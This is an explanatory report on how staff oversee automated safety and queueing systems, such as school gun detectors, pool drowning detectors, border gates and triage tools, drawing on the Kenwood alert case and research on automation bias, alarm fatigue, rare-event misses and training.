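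Omnilert says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is sensible as a rule for a single image. The Lawyers' Committee similarly wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Anyone who is worried about the same picture should go back to the reviewers who cancelled the alert. But anyone with new evidence should be able to raise a new alarm without asking them, because they judged only that picture and not whether the building was safe. For example, neither rule should apply to a teacher who sees a gun ten minutes after reviewers have cancelled an alert about a bag of crisps.

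### When there is no alert to override

None of the five powers would have helped at Antioch High School in January 2025, because the software raised no alert.

In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company responsible for installing and maintaining the system. The student alleges that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit what the software can detect. No court has found these claims to be true, and Omnilert attributes the missed detection to a gap in camera coverage.

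On either account, staff needed a way to raise the alarm that didn't depend on the detector. This might be a panic button, a radio code or a phone number that works from any room, and it should trigger the same response as a validated alert. Staff also need to know which areas the detector doesn't cover. A lunchroom supervisor who thinks the cameras cover the whole cafeteria may mistake the lack of an alert for evidence that the whole room is safe.

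### Cancelling an alert and raising an alarm

Staff should need much more certainty to cancel a safety alert than to raise an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm of failing to respond to a real danger and *F* the harm of responding when there is none. Responding is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so the break-even probability is *F* / (*F* + *M*).

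If a missed drowning were 99 times as bad as a needless rescue attempt (the real ratio is surely higher), the break-even point would be a 1% chance that the swimmer is drowning. A lifeguard should then attempt a rescue even if they think the chance is just over 1%, and should cancel an alert only when at least 99% sure that the swimmer is fine. Staff therefore need much more certainty to cancel an alarm than to raise one.

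A wrong cancellation is also less likely to be noticed than a false alarm, because other people come to look after an alarm but stand down after a cancellation. Operators should therefore let anyone raise an alarm, but reserve cancellation for people who have seen the evidence and know how to judge it.

A gun alert complicates this because the response can itself be dangerous. Armed officers running towards a group of teenagers might shoot one of them, so *F* is much larger than at a pool, and the break-even point is higher. The response should therefore match the strength of the suspicion. A staff member with a faint suspicion might be right to lock a door or ask a colleague to look, but wrong to report an armed person. At Kenwood, one person looking at a phone feared the worst, and that led directly to the most forceful response available.

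The required certainty is also harder to reach for some alerts than for others. Parker and Pryce describe a New York subway pilot in which Evolv's scanners produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns in about 3,000 searches, so around nine in ten alerts were false. A guard can settle an alert like these by looking in the bag, but a reviewer who has only a picture from a camera across a car park may need to look through another camera or send someone who can see the person directly.

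### What happens when the system is off

Staff who stop a system need to know what will replace it. When a pool's drowning detector is switched off, the lifeguards keep watching the water, but this works only if the operator hasn't cut their number since buying the detector.

A gun detector is harder to replace. Baltimore County's other security measures include safety assistants, resource officers, entrance vestibules and a second weapons detection system. None of these does the same job as software running on more than 7,000 cameras, or 9,500 by the inspector general's count. If one person could watch 20 feeds at once, the county would need 350 people on duty to watch 7,000. A realistic fallback would be to put more staff at entrances when students arrive and leave, without trying to replace the camera coverage.

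The county may need such a plan even if it never chooses to stop the system, because a court order, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy could leave it without the detector at short notice. The students have asked the court to bar the county from using Omnilert's detector, or comparable systems, until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

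The difficulty with queues is capacity. Suppose a bank of border gates handles 600 travellers an hour and an officer at a desk handles 60. If a supervisor closes the gates with three desks open, the queue will grow by 420 people an hour, and it would take seven more officers to keep up. If the supervisor can't call on them, the stop button is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because pressing it causes another crisis.

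A written fallback plan should name the person who can call in extra staff and say how few staff there must be before the service slows down or closes. It should also specify the state in which equipment stops, which differs from place to place. A border gate that loses its software should stay shut so that nobody enters unchecked, but a school door should still let people out. A hospital that stops an automated triage list needs a recent copy of it, or staff won't know who was waiting or how urgent each case seemed.

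Restarting a system needs more caution than stopping it. The person who stopped it may be under pressure to get the queue moving again, so someone else should confirm that the fault is gone. This second person can be on call, because a delay in restarting usually does less harm than a delay in stopping, as long as the fallback works.

### Queues: moving one person changes everyone's wait

Staff can override an automated queue by moving a person forward, by opening a manual lane or by suspending the automated ordering altogether.

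When staff move someone forward in a queue, they replace the system's decision about one person, but they also affect others. Suppose eleven people are waiting for one clinician, who spends 12 minutes with each. Moving the last person to the front shortens that person's wait by two hours and makes each of the other ten wait 12 minutes longer, which also adds up to two hours. The total waiting time is unchanged, so the case for the override depends entirely on that person's greater need. If the patient at the back has chest pain and the others have sprained ankles, the override is clearly justified.

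The same reasoning applies to a lost child in an airport queue or a traveller who can't stand for long. Software that orders people by arrival time doesn't account for either. Frontline staff should be able to move such people forward immediately, without a second signature, because a mistake delays others by only a few minutes.

A manual lane can shorten the total wait, but only with extra staff. If the officer comes from another desk, the lane mostly shifts the delay to that desk. It may still be worth opening for people the automated route serves badly, such as travellers the gates keep rejecting.

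The equipment's error rate determines how many staff a manual lane needs. Scanners in the New York pilot raised about 43 alerts per 1,000 searches, compared with about 300 per 1,000 entries in Baltimore's high schools. If each check takes 30 seconds, the alerts from 1,000 people would take about 22 minutes of staff time at the New York rate and two and a half hours at the Baltimore rate. If those people all arrived within half an hour, one guard could handle the checks at the New York rate, but the Baltimore rate would require five guards working without a pause. A school that assigned only one would put pressure on that person to wave students through.

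Staff need the power to suspend automated ordering when a fault affects many people at once. A triage tool may be using stale data, or may keep ranking one group of patients too low. If a nurse has to correct the position of every fourth patient, individual corrections are not enough. The shift lead should be able to switch to a simpler order, such as the nurse's own urgency category and then time of arrival. The plan could set a trigger for the switch, such as a certain number of corrections within an hour, so that it doesn't depend on someone being bold enough to decide.

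### Overriding a triage ranking

In an emergency department, raising and lowering a patient's priority need different rules, for the same reason that raising and cancelling an alarm do. A nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than the tool suggests should be able to move them up at once. If the nurse is wrong, other patients wait a little longer. Wrongly moving a patient down may leave a seriously ill person unchecked in the waiting room, so a colleague should check the decision, and staff should reassess the patient after a fixed time.

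Hospitals should be careful about judging a tool that ranks patients by how often nurses agree with it. A nurse who never changes a ranking may be confirming good rankings or accepting bad ones, and the agreement rate would be 100% in both cases. To tell which, the hospital would have to compare the rankings with how ill the patients turned out to be. For at least a sample of patients, it would also need to record the nurse's own judgement before showing the tool's ranking, since people tend to defer to a system's suggestion once they have seen it.

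Average waiting time can mislead too. In the example of the eleven patients, the average is the same whether the person with chest pain goes first or last. The hospital would learn more from how long the most urgent patients waited and how many people deteriorated while waiting.

### Discretion and favouritism

Staff who can move people forward in a queue can use that power to favor their friends. Even honest staff will differ, so the same patient might get priority from one nurse and not from another. Automated ordering has the advantage of applying the same rule to everyone, but it also repeats any mistake in that rule, and it can't respond to information that nobody entered.

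Human discretion can be biased even when the software is not. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. Engel said the communication failures probably wouldn't have happened in that case. The inspector general's finding on bias doesn't resolve their concern, because it was about the software, and a person decided to report the alert. Their suspicion may be wrong, but an operator can't determine that by checking only its software for bias.

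A hospital or airport can list the usual reasons for moving someone forward in a queue, such as pain, disability, pregnancy or a child travelling alone, and let staff choose "other" with a short explanation. Staff who know the person waiting should hand the decision to a colleague. Posting a notice that staff may see some people out of turn would also make a fair override look less like queue-jumping.

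Staff should be able to record each override in seconds, because a long form would discourage justified overrides as well as improper ones. If staff choose a reason from a short list, a manager can see whether one of them moves people forward five times as often as the others, or whether certain groups rarely benefit. Such a difference is a reason to talk to the staff involved, but it doesn't prove favouritism, since a nurse on the night shift sees different patients.

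### Who takes the blame

An overseer can be held responsible for an outcome they had little control over. Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure that began elsewhere.

The reactions to Kenwood partly fit this description. The superintendent said the system "did what it was supposed to do", Omnilert told CBS News that it had "operated as designed", and police defended their officers. If the software, the supplier and the police all performed properly, the principal is the obvious person left to blame. But she was using a display that could hide the cancellation, and the inspector general could not verify that administrators had received the training the school system described.

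Although the procedure gave her no role in validating alerts, she was not powerless, because the school system expected administrators to work directly with its central security staff. Elish's argument better fits someone with no real alternative, such as an officer who must watch a row of gates without the information needed to tell a good match from a bad one. At Kenwood, the principal, the people who designed the alerts and those who wrote the procedures all had some control. The students' lawsuit treats responsibility as shared, naming Omnilert, the county, the board of education, and individual school and police officials.

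Fear of blame can also distort the next decision. An overseer who overrides a correct output has only their own judgement to point to, so they may find it safer to follow an output they think is probably wrong and blame the system if it is. Punishing false alarms has a similar effect. If a school disciplined everyone who reported a gun that turned out to be something else, staff would hesitate to report a real one.

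Operators can reduce this pressure by promising not to discipline anyone who overrides in good faith. To be useful, the promise has to cover overrides that turn out to be wrong, provided that the person was authorised to override, acted on the information available and gave an honest reason. It shouldn't cover overrides made as favours or by staff who refused to look at evidence readily at hand. The policy could shelter careless staff, but that risk is smaller if managers apply the same standard to people who accept a wrong output without checking, since accepting an output is also a decision.

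An employer's promise doesn't bind anyone else. According to IBTimes UK, the defendants in the Kenwood lawsuit include the executive director of school safety, one of the three people who correctly cancelled the alert. The students accuse school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, which may explain why he is being sued. Operators should tell overseers in advance whether they will pay for legal representation and any damages, and whether this includes agency staff.

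## Why staff with the power to override miss errors

Some overseers see an error but hesitate to correct it because they fear the consequences. Others have the authority, the time and their manager's support, but never notice the error or never check. Four mechanisms explain much of this.

| Mechanism | What happens | What drives it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The overseer follows the system's output, or its silence, without adequate checking | Having the system at all | A lifeguard scans the water less because the detector is quiet |
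| Loss of vigilance | The overseer notices less as the watch goes on | Time on watch | An officer overlooks a gate fault late in a shift |
| Alarm fatigue | The overseer responds to alerts slowly, carelessly or not at all | Repeated false alerts | A guard waves a flagged student through without opening the bag |
| Low-prevalence effect | The overseer misses rare targets more often than common ones | The rarity of real events | A reviewer cancels the year's only real gun alert |

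Fatigue and the rarity of real threats often occur together, but they need different remedies. A break helps an officer who has watched the gates for two hours, but it doesn't change how rarely a gun alert turns out to be a real gun.

### Following the system, or its silence

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

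To measure both, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task lasting a little over an hour. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Participants who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while participants without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups worked for the same time and had the same break, so tiredness alone can't explain the gap. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

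Even so, participants with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They did better on the many events that the aid announced correctly and worse on the few that it missed or got wrong. An operator can't tell from the totals whether such an aid is worth using. A pool would be worse off with a detector that helped lifeguards reach ten tired swimmers slightly sooner but led them to miss one silent drowning.

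The students in the laboratory were kept busy with a joystick, and most work in a public facility keeps staff busy too, although nobody was hurt when a student missed a gauge. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A lifeguard also has to enforce rules and answer parents' questions, so the effect could be larger at a crowded pool than it was in the laboratory.

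Expertise doesn't remove the bias either. The European Union briefing describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were susceptible too. This is closer to real work than a flight game, although radiologists read still images rather than watching a hall full of moving people.

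### Watching for too long

People can lose vigilance without an AI system, but an AI system changes the job. Someone who used to check passports now watches machines do it and has much less to do between errors.

This loss matters most when the signal is brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use signals that appear and vanish, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A lifeguard's work is closer to a vigilance task, since a swimmer can slip under while the lifeguard is looking elsewhere. A reviewer of gun alerts sees an image that stays on the screen, so pressure to decide quickly may do more harm than a long shift.

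People can miss more when others are watching with them. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people looked for brief flashes on a computer screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing: people try less hard when others share the task. Three lifeguards who all watch the whole pool could have the same problem, which is a reason to give each a zone. The decline over time needs a different fix, a limit on how long anyone watches without a break.

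### Too many false alerts

Alarm fatigue is the opposite of automation bias, because the overseer trusts the system too little. The same guard can have both, ignoring the scanner when it beeps and assuming a student is unarmed when it doesn't.

When most alerts are false, ignoring any one of them can look reasonable. In the New York subway pilot, about nine in ten of Evolv's alerts were false. Suppose a guard had learned this and opened only one in ten flagged bags, chosen at random. The guard would have saved a lot of time and been right to skip most of the bags, but would have missed about 11 of the 12 knives in them.

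Organisations can develop alert fatigue, just as individual staff can. Hempfield Area High School's fatigue ended with the school switching its detector off, which at least made the lack of protection obvious. A school that leaves its detector on when nobody looks at the alerts is worse off, because parents and managers still think the detector works.

Noise probably adds to the problem in a public hall. An audible alarm at a pool must be heard over whistles and shouting, and staff who can't tell which swimmer it refers to will find it easier to ignore. Testing the same alarm in a quiet office would not reveal this.

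### Rare events

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wide attention to the low-prevalence effect with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

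When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, decide faster that nothing is there, and look at fewer objects in each image (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews these findings). Trained and experienced people show this low-prevalence effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers noticed road hazards less often when hazards became rare.

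The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, possibly because the task was easy. This is mildly encouraging for a gun detector whose cameras produce sharp, close pictures, but much less so for one that shows a blurred figure across a car park.

Most of these experiments used still images, so their results apply best to people reviewing alerts at a desk. But the effect also occurs in moving scenes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes it there to how much evidence people need before something registers as a target, not to ending the search too early. If the same is true at a pool, telling lifeguards to scan for longer won't be enough. They also need to know what a quiet drowning looks like,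 so that they can notice one from weaker evidence.

When real emergencies are rare, accuracy can be a misleading measure of an overseer's work. Suppose a gun detector sends a reviewer ten alerts a day, or 3,650 a year, and only one of them is real. A reviewer who cancels every alert without looking is right 99.97% of the time but misses the real gun. A second reviewer examines every picture, recognises the real gun and wrongly escalates 1% of the false alerts. This reviewer makes about 36 mistakes a year and is right 99% of the time, so the careful reviewer has the lower accuracy.

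The operator should instead count separately how many real emergencies reviewers catch and how many false alerts they pass on. Even then, there would be only ten real emergencies to count after ten years. If four reviewers shared the work equally, each would see a real alert about once every four years. All their other alerts would be false, so they would learn from experience that cancelling is correct.

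Some of the reviewers' caution is rational. Before anyone looks at the picture, the odds that an alert is real are 1 to 3,649. To raise the chance to 1%, the picture would have to be about 37 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alert. A reviewer is right to want good evidence at those odds, though less of it when someone could die because of a miss.

Real events in this example are also far rarer, at about 0.03%, than the 1% in Wolfe's baggage task. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. A miss rate measured when targets appear in 1% or 10% of cases may not stay the same at such low rates.

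### Overriding a system that was right

Overseers can also do harm by correcting outputs that didn't need it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and showed each 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals chose one applicant from each pair, and their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed on a real task.

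A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with AI which kind of system they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. However, the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overestimated how good the advice was.

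The EU Policy Lab (2024), which worked on the study, said that overseers largely ignored the AI. Yet even its weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the discriminatory system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. An operator could therefore see staff often disagree with a system and wrongly conclude that its bias had no effect.

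Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Skitka's students did nearly the opposite. The tasks may explain the difference. The students had seconds to press a button while their hands were busy, whereas the professionals had time to think and firm views about what makes a good applicant. If so, an officer watching a row of gates is more likely to trust the system too much, and an experienced triage nurse is more likely to trust it too little. But this is only a guess from two experiments, and a nurse working at night with a full waiting room may behave more like the students.

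Unnecessary overrides matter because the system is sometimes better than the person. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone, and that human involvement tends to reduce accuracy in tasks where AI exceeds human expertise. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat "synergy", in which people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, as the most demanding form of effective oversight. A triage nurse needs something like synergy, but a lifeguard can manage with less because an unnecessary check on a swimmer does very little harm.

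In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A hospital could show nurses what happened to the patients they moved up or down, which would help both those who override too often and those who override too rarely.

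### Fewer alerts, and better ones

Cutting false alerts gives staff more time for each one and should ease alarm fatigue, but it helps less with the rarity of real alerts. If the reviewer in the invented example received a tenth as many alerts, one in 365 would be real, or about 2.7 per 1,000. That is still slightly rarer than breast cancer among women attending screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cases per 1,000.

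An operator can cut false alerts by raising the detector's threshold, but this can remove real alerts too. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of real alerts, and a stricter threshold makes the detector miss one in five of the real events it used to flag. Reviewers would then have to catch 75% of the remaining real alerts, up from 60%, to catch as many emergencies as before. It is safer to start by dealing with specific sources of unnecessary alerts, such as a reflection that sets off one camera every afternoon, or repeated alerts about the same object.

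*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, which suggests that adding a delay to the "cancel" button may not fix the problem. The only method that improved detection was interrupting the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. This also raised the number of false alarms.

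A review centre could copy the method by having staff start each shift with a few minutes of practice on pictures, many showing guns, and then showing them the correct answers. The extra false alarms would be tolerable if staff responded by taking a second look, but not if they sent armed police. The method suits desk staff better than lifeguards, who can't stop watching the water to practise.

Rewards may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity affected performance more than reward did. If a school thanked reviewers equally for every correct decision, 3,649 of the thanks would be for cancelling and only one would be for finding the gun. The school would do better to praise only catches, including those in drills.

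Workload also affects how people check an AI system's output. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on those answers. These were design workshops, so they can't show that selective checking catches more errors. At an airport, selective checking would mean telling officers which gates or lighting conditions cause the most trouble. A lifeguard can't be selective in the same way, because a swimmer may drown in a part of the pool where the detector usually performs well.

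### Showing how unsure the system is

The European Union briefing recommends that systems give overseers confidence scores, but Skitka's results suggest that knowing a system is fallible is not enough to stop people from following its errors. The students with the aid thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

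General reminders work no better. In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction the aid gave to half of the participants, and they made as many errors as the rest. A reminder that appears on every output doesn't help anyone tell which outputs are wrong.

A confidence score can do that if it varies with how reliable the system is. The 90% score on the Kenwood alert was a poor guide. A more accurate display might show that none of the last 200 alerts from this camera was real, but that could make the low-prevalence effect worse by leading the reviewer to expect nothing. It seems better to show, alongside the score, why this particular picture is doubtful, for instance because a hand hides half the object, and to offer a second camera angle.

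### Judging before seeing the answer

Having triage nurses record their own urgency category before they see the tool's ranking helps a hospital judge the tool, and might also protect the nurses' judgement. A wrong ranking could not influence the first assessment, and the nurse and the hospital could both see any disagreement.

The evidence for having staff make their own judgement before they see the system's answer is indirect. Skitka's students who worked without the aid missed only 3% of the events that it failed to announce to the others, so people could spot these events on their own. The radiologists' results also support the idea, since wrong suggestions made them less accurate. Neither experiment tested whether judging first would have protected people who then saw the system's answer. Judging first could also make the opposite error more common, because a nurse who has already chosen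 a category may stick to it when the tool correctly suggests another.

The method is also hard to use with alerts, because an alert is the system's answer. A review centre could still show the picture for a second or two before adding the score and the box around the suspected gun. At a pool even that delay is pointless, because the lifeguard should look at the swimmer immediately. The design should make this easy by giving a location and letting the lifeguard judge what is wrong.

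### Holding people accountable

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested the effect of accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights that included automation failures. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This comparison was made after the fact, so it doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, as careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

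A signed form that makes the overseer responsible is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Accountability can even discourage staff from correcting errors, as it did in Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the European Union briefing, the advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

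The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. After an incident at a public facility, a reviewer who sincerely recalls seeing a cancellation notice, or a lifeguard who recalls hearing an alarm, may also be wrong. Operators need a log of what the screen displayed, and they shouldn't treat an honest mistake of memory as a lie.

### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second person often doesn't reduce errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 pairs made as many omission and commission errors as 48 people working alone. The second person in each pair had to solve multiplication problems as well as monitor the instruments, which may have reduced the benefit, but second reviewers in real facilities usually have other work too. Wolfe and colleagues also found that having two people search together didn't improve the detection of rare targets.

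Results look better when two people read images separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether inserting extra images with known targets would beat double screening, and found that the added images did not improve sensitivity. Readers are less tempted to rely on a partner when they work separately and neither knows what the other decided.

The rule for combining the two judgements then makes a large difference. Suppose each reader misses 40% of real alerts and their errors are independent. If either reader can raise the alarm, an event goes unnoticed only when both miss it, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both must agree before anyone acts, they miss 64%, because both recognise only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Real readers tend to struggle with the same blurred pictures, so the first rule would help less than this.

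The EU AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects someone the system has wrongly identified, but the same rule would be dangerous for drowning alerts. For safety alerts, one person should be enough to raise the alarm.

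## Training: what staff must be able to do and what teaching achieves

Training can make overseers less likely to miss errors or follow wrong advice, but trained people still do both. How much it helps depends partly on which of four things the operator means by "training".

General AI literacy means knowing what AI systems do and why they fail. Instruction on one system covers the detector or gate that staff will use, including where it performs badly. Practice means doing the work, such as cancelling an alert or running the service with the system off. Assessed competence means someone has watched a person do these tasks and recorded the result.

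A lifeguard who has attended an hour's talk on AI may not know which corner of the pool the cameras can't see, and may never have switched the detector off. An attendance list wouldn't show either gap. Baltimore County didn't provide even an attendance list for its administrators' training before the Kenwood alert.

### What an overseer must be able to show

The European Union briefing lists the minimum that training should cover: how the system works, examples of its failures, the procedures, the tools for regaining control, and the purpose of the human task. Staff should know, for example, whether a false alert or a miss does more harm. They also need criteria for decisions with no clear right answer, such as who most deserves to move up a queue.

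These are things to teach. An operator also needs to check what staff can do afterwards, and six abilities cover most of an overseer's job:

| Ability | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| Name the system's known failures | Ask at the post which places, objects and lighting cause trouble |
| Judge an alert | Show recorded alerts, real and false, with the time limit staff have on shift |
| Override it | Have the person cancel a test alert and stop the system on the real equipment |
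| Tell the others | Ask everyone who received the test alert whether they know its current status |
| Run the service without the system | Switch the system off during a quiet period, with extra staff present |
| Record the event | Compare the written entry with the system's log |

Training can easily neglect how to judge an alert because the skill looks like common sense. Courts in the Basque Country have used a tool called EPV-R since 2010 to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. According to the EU briefing, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically.

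A test of this ability needs enough cases. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of real guns in pictures would still recognise all five guns in a five-gun test about 8% of the time. With ten guns and a pass mark of nine, the same reviewer would pass less than 5% of the time, while a colleague who recognises 95% would pass about 91% of the time. The test must also include harmless pictures and limit false alarms, or someone could pass by calling everything a gun.

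Asking staff how confident they feel is no substitute for testing whether they can find defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks even though their success in finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, so an assessor who only watched for activity would have passed them, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

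### Choosing which failures to teach

Staff can't memorise every mistake a system has made. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing which error patterns to teach. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of correct outputs that fit it.

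Suppose a row of border gates wrongly rejects 200 travellers in a week. Sixty of those errors happened at gate 4 in low morning sun, and the gate handled another 90 travellers correctly in the same conditions. This pattern has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of about 0.67, so the gate is wrong 40% of the time in those conditions. "Busy mornings" might cover 120 of the 200 errors, but if the gates also handled 6,000 travellers correctly in those hours, the error ratio is only 0.02. Officers can act on a warning about gate 4 in low sun, but a warning about busy mornings would lead them to doubt decisions that are almost all correct.

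Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people where a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) tended to fail on exam questions, and 18 of them became better at predicting its failures. But the study had no control group and tested people on the same questions before and after the teaching. An earlier study with the same teaching material found that it didn't help people and the model answer more questions correctly together. An overseer who can tell that a system is likely to be wrong still needs to know the job to find the right answer.

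People also applied the lessons to cases they didn't fit. On questions about machine learning, their accuracy in predicting the model's failures fell from 50% to 8%. This kind of mistake could be deadly at a pool, where a lifeguard who has learned that afternoon glare sets off false alerts might dismiss a real one because the sun is out. Staff should be taught to check every safety alert and to use what they know about false alerts only to decide how to check, perhaps by moving to a spot without glare.

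### Practising with a system that fails

Telling people that a system can fail is much less effective than letting them experience it, at least for the first failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis and a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of ten faults for the other, and feedback from the experimenter made sure that those students noticed.

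During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid correctly announced nine faults and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. These percentages match eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. With groups this small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

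When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups performed almost equally, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The warned students seem to have learned from a single real miss what the others had learned during practice. At a pool, a swimmer could die because of such a miss, so staff should learn this lesson in a drill.

The practice did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, in about equal proportions in both groups. One in five of those who followed it had looked at all the information that proved it wrong. The pattern was reversed in a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues also describe. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully, but it didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

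A guard at a school scanner therefore needs to practise with a knife the scanner misses and a laptop it flags. A triage nurse needs to see the tool rank a very sick patient too low and leave someone off the list.

Practice reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with the spacecraft experiment, where nearly a fifth of the students who had practised still missed the fault. An operator should plan for similar misses by trained staff, for instance by keeping a way for swimmers and bystanders to raise the alarm.

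### What general AI courses achieve

Twenty hours of AI training did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the randomised trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants had completed a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

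Half of the physicians got the chatbot's recommendations unaltered and scored 84.9% on average. The others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

The trial can't settle whether training is useless, because it had no untrained group. Physicians without the course might have done even worse. The share of flawed advice was also very high, and a tool that was wrong in half of all cases would probably not stay in use for long. The trial does show that a certificate from a 20-hour course doesn't make someone a reliable check on a system.

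A much shorter course did change behaviour among French pupils aged about 13 to 15. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop on language models with 40 who hadn't. Two days later, all of them solved science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask it, and some of these questions left out important details. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others.

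The school assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so part of the difference may have come from which pupils were tested. Even if the workshop caused all of it, pupils who had just attended still accepted half of the poor questions. Pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking didn't reliably predict how they behaved, which is another reason to assess staff by what they do.

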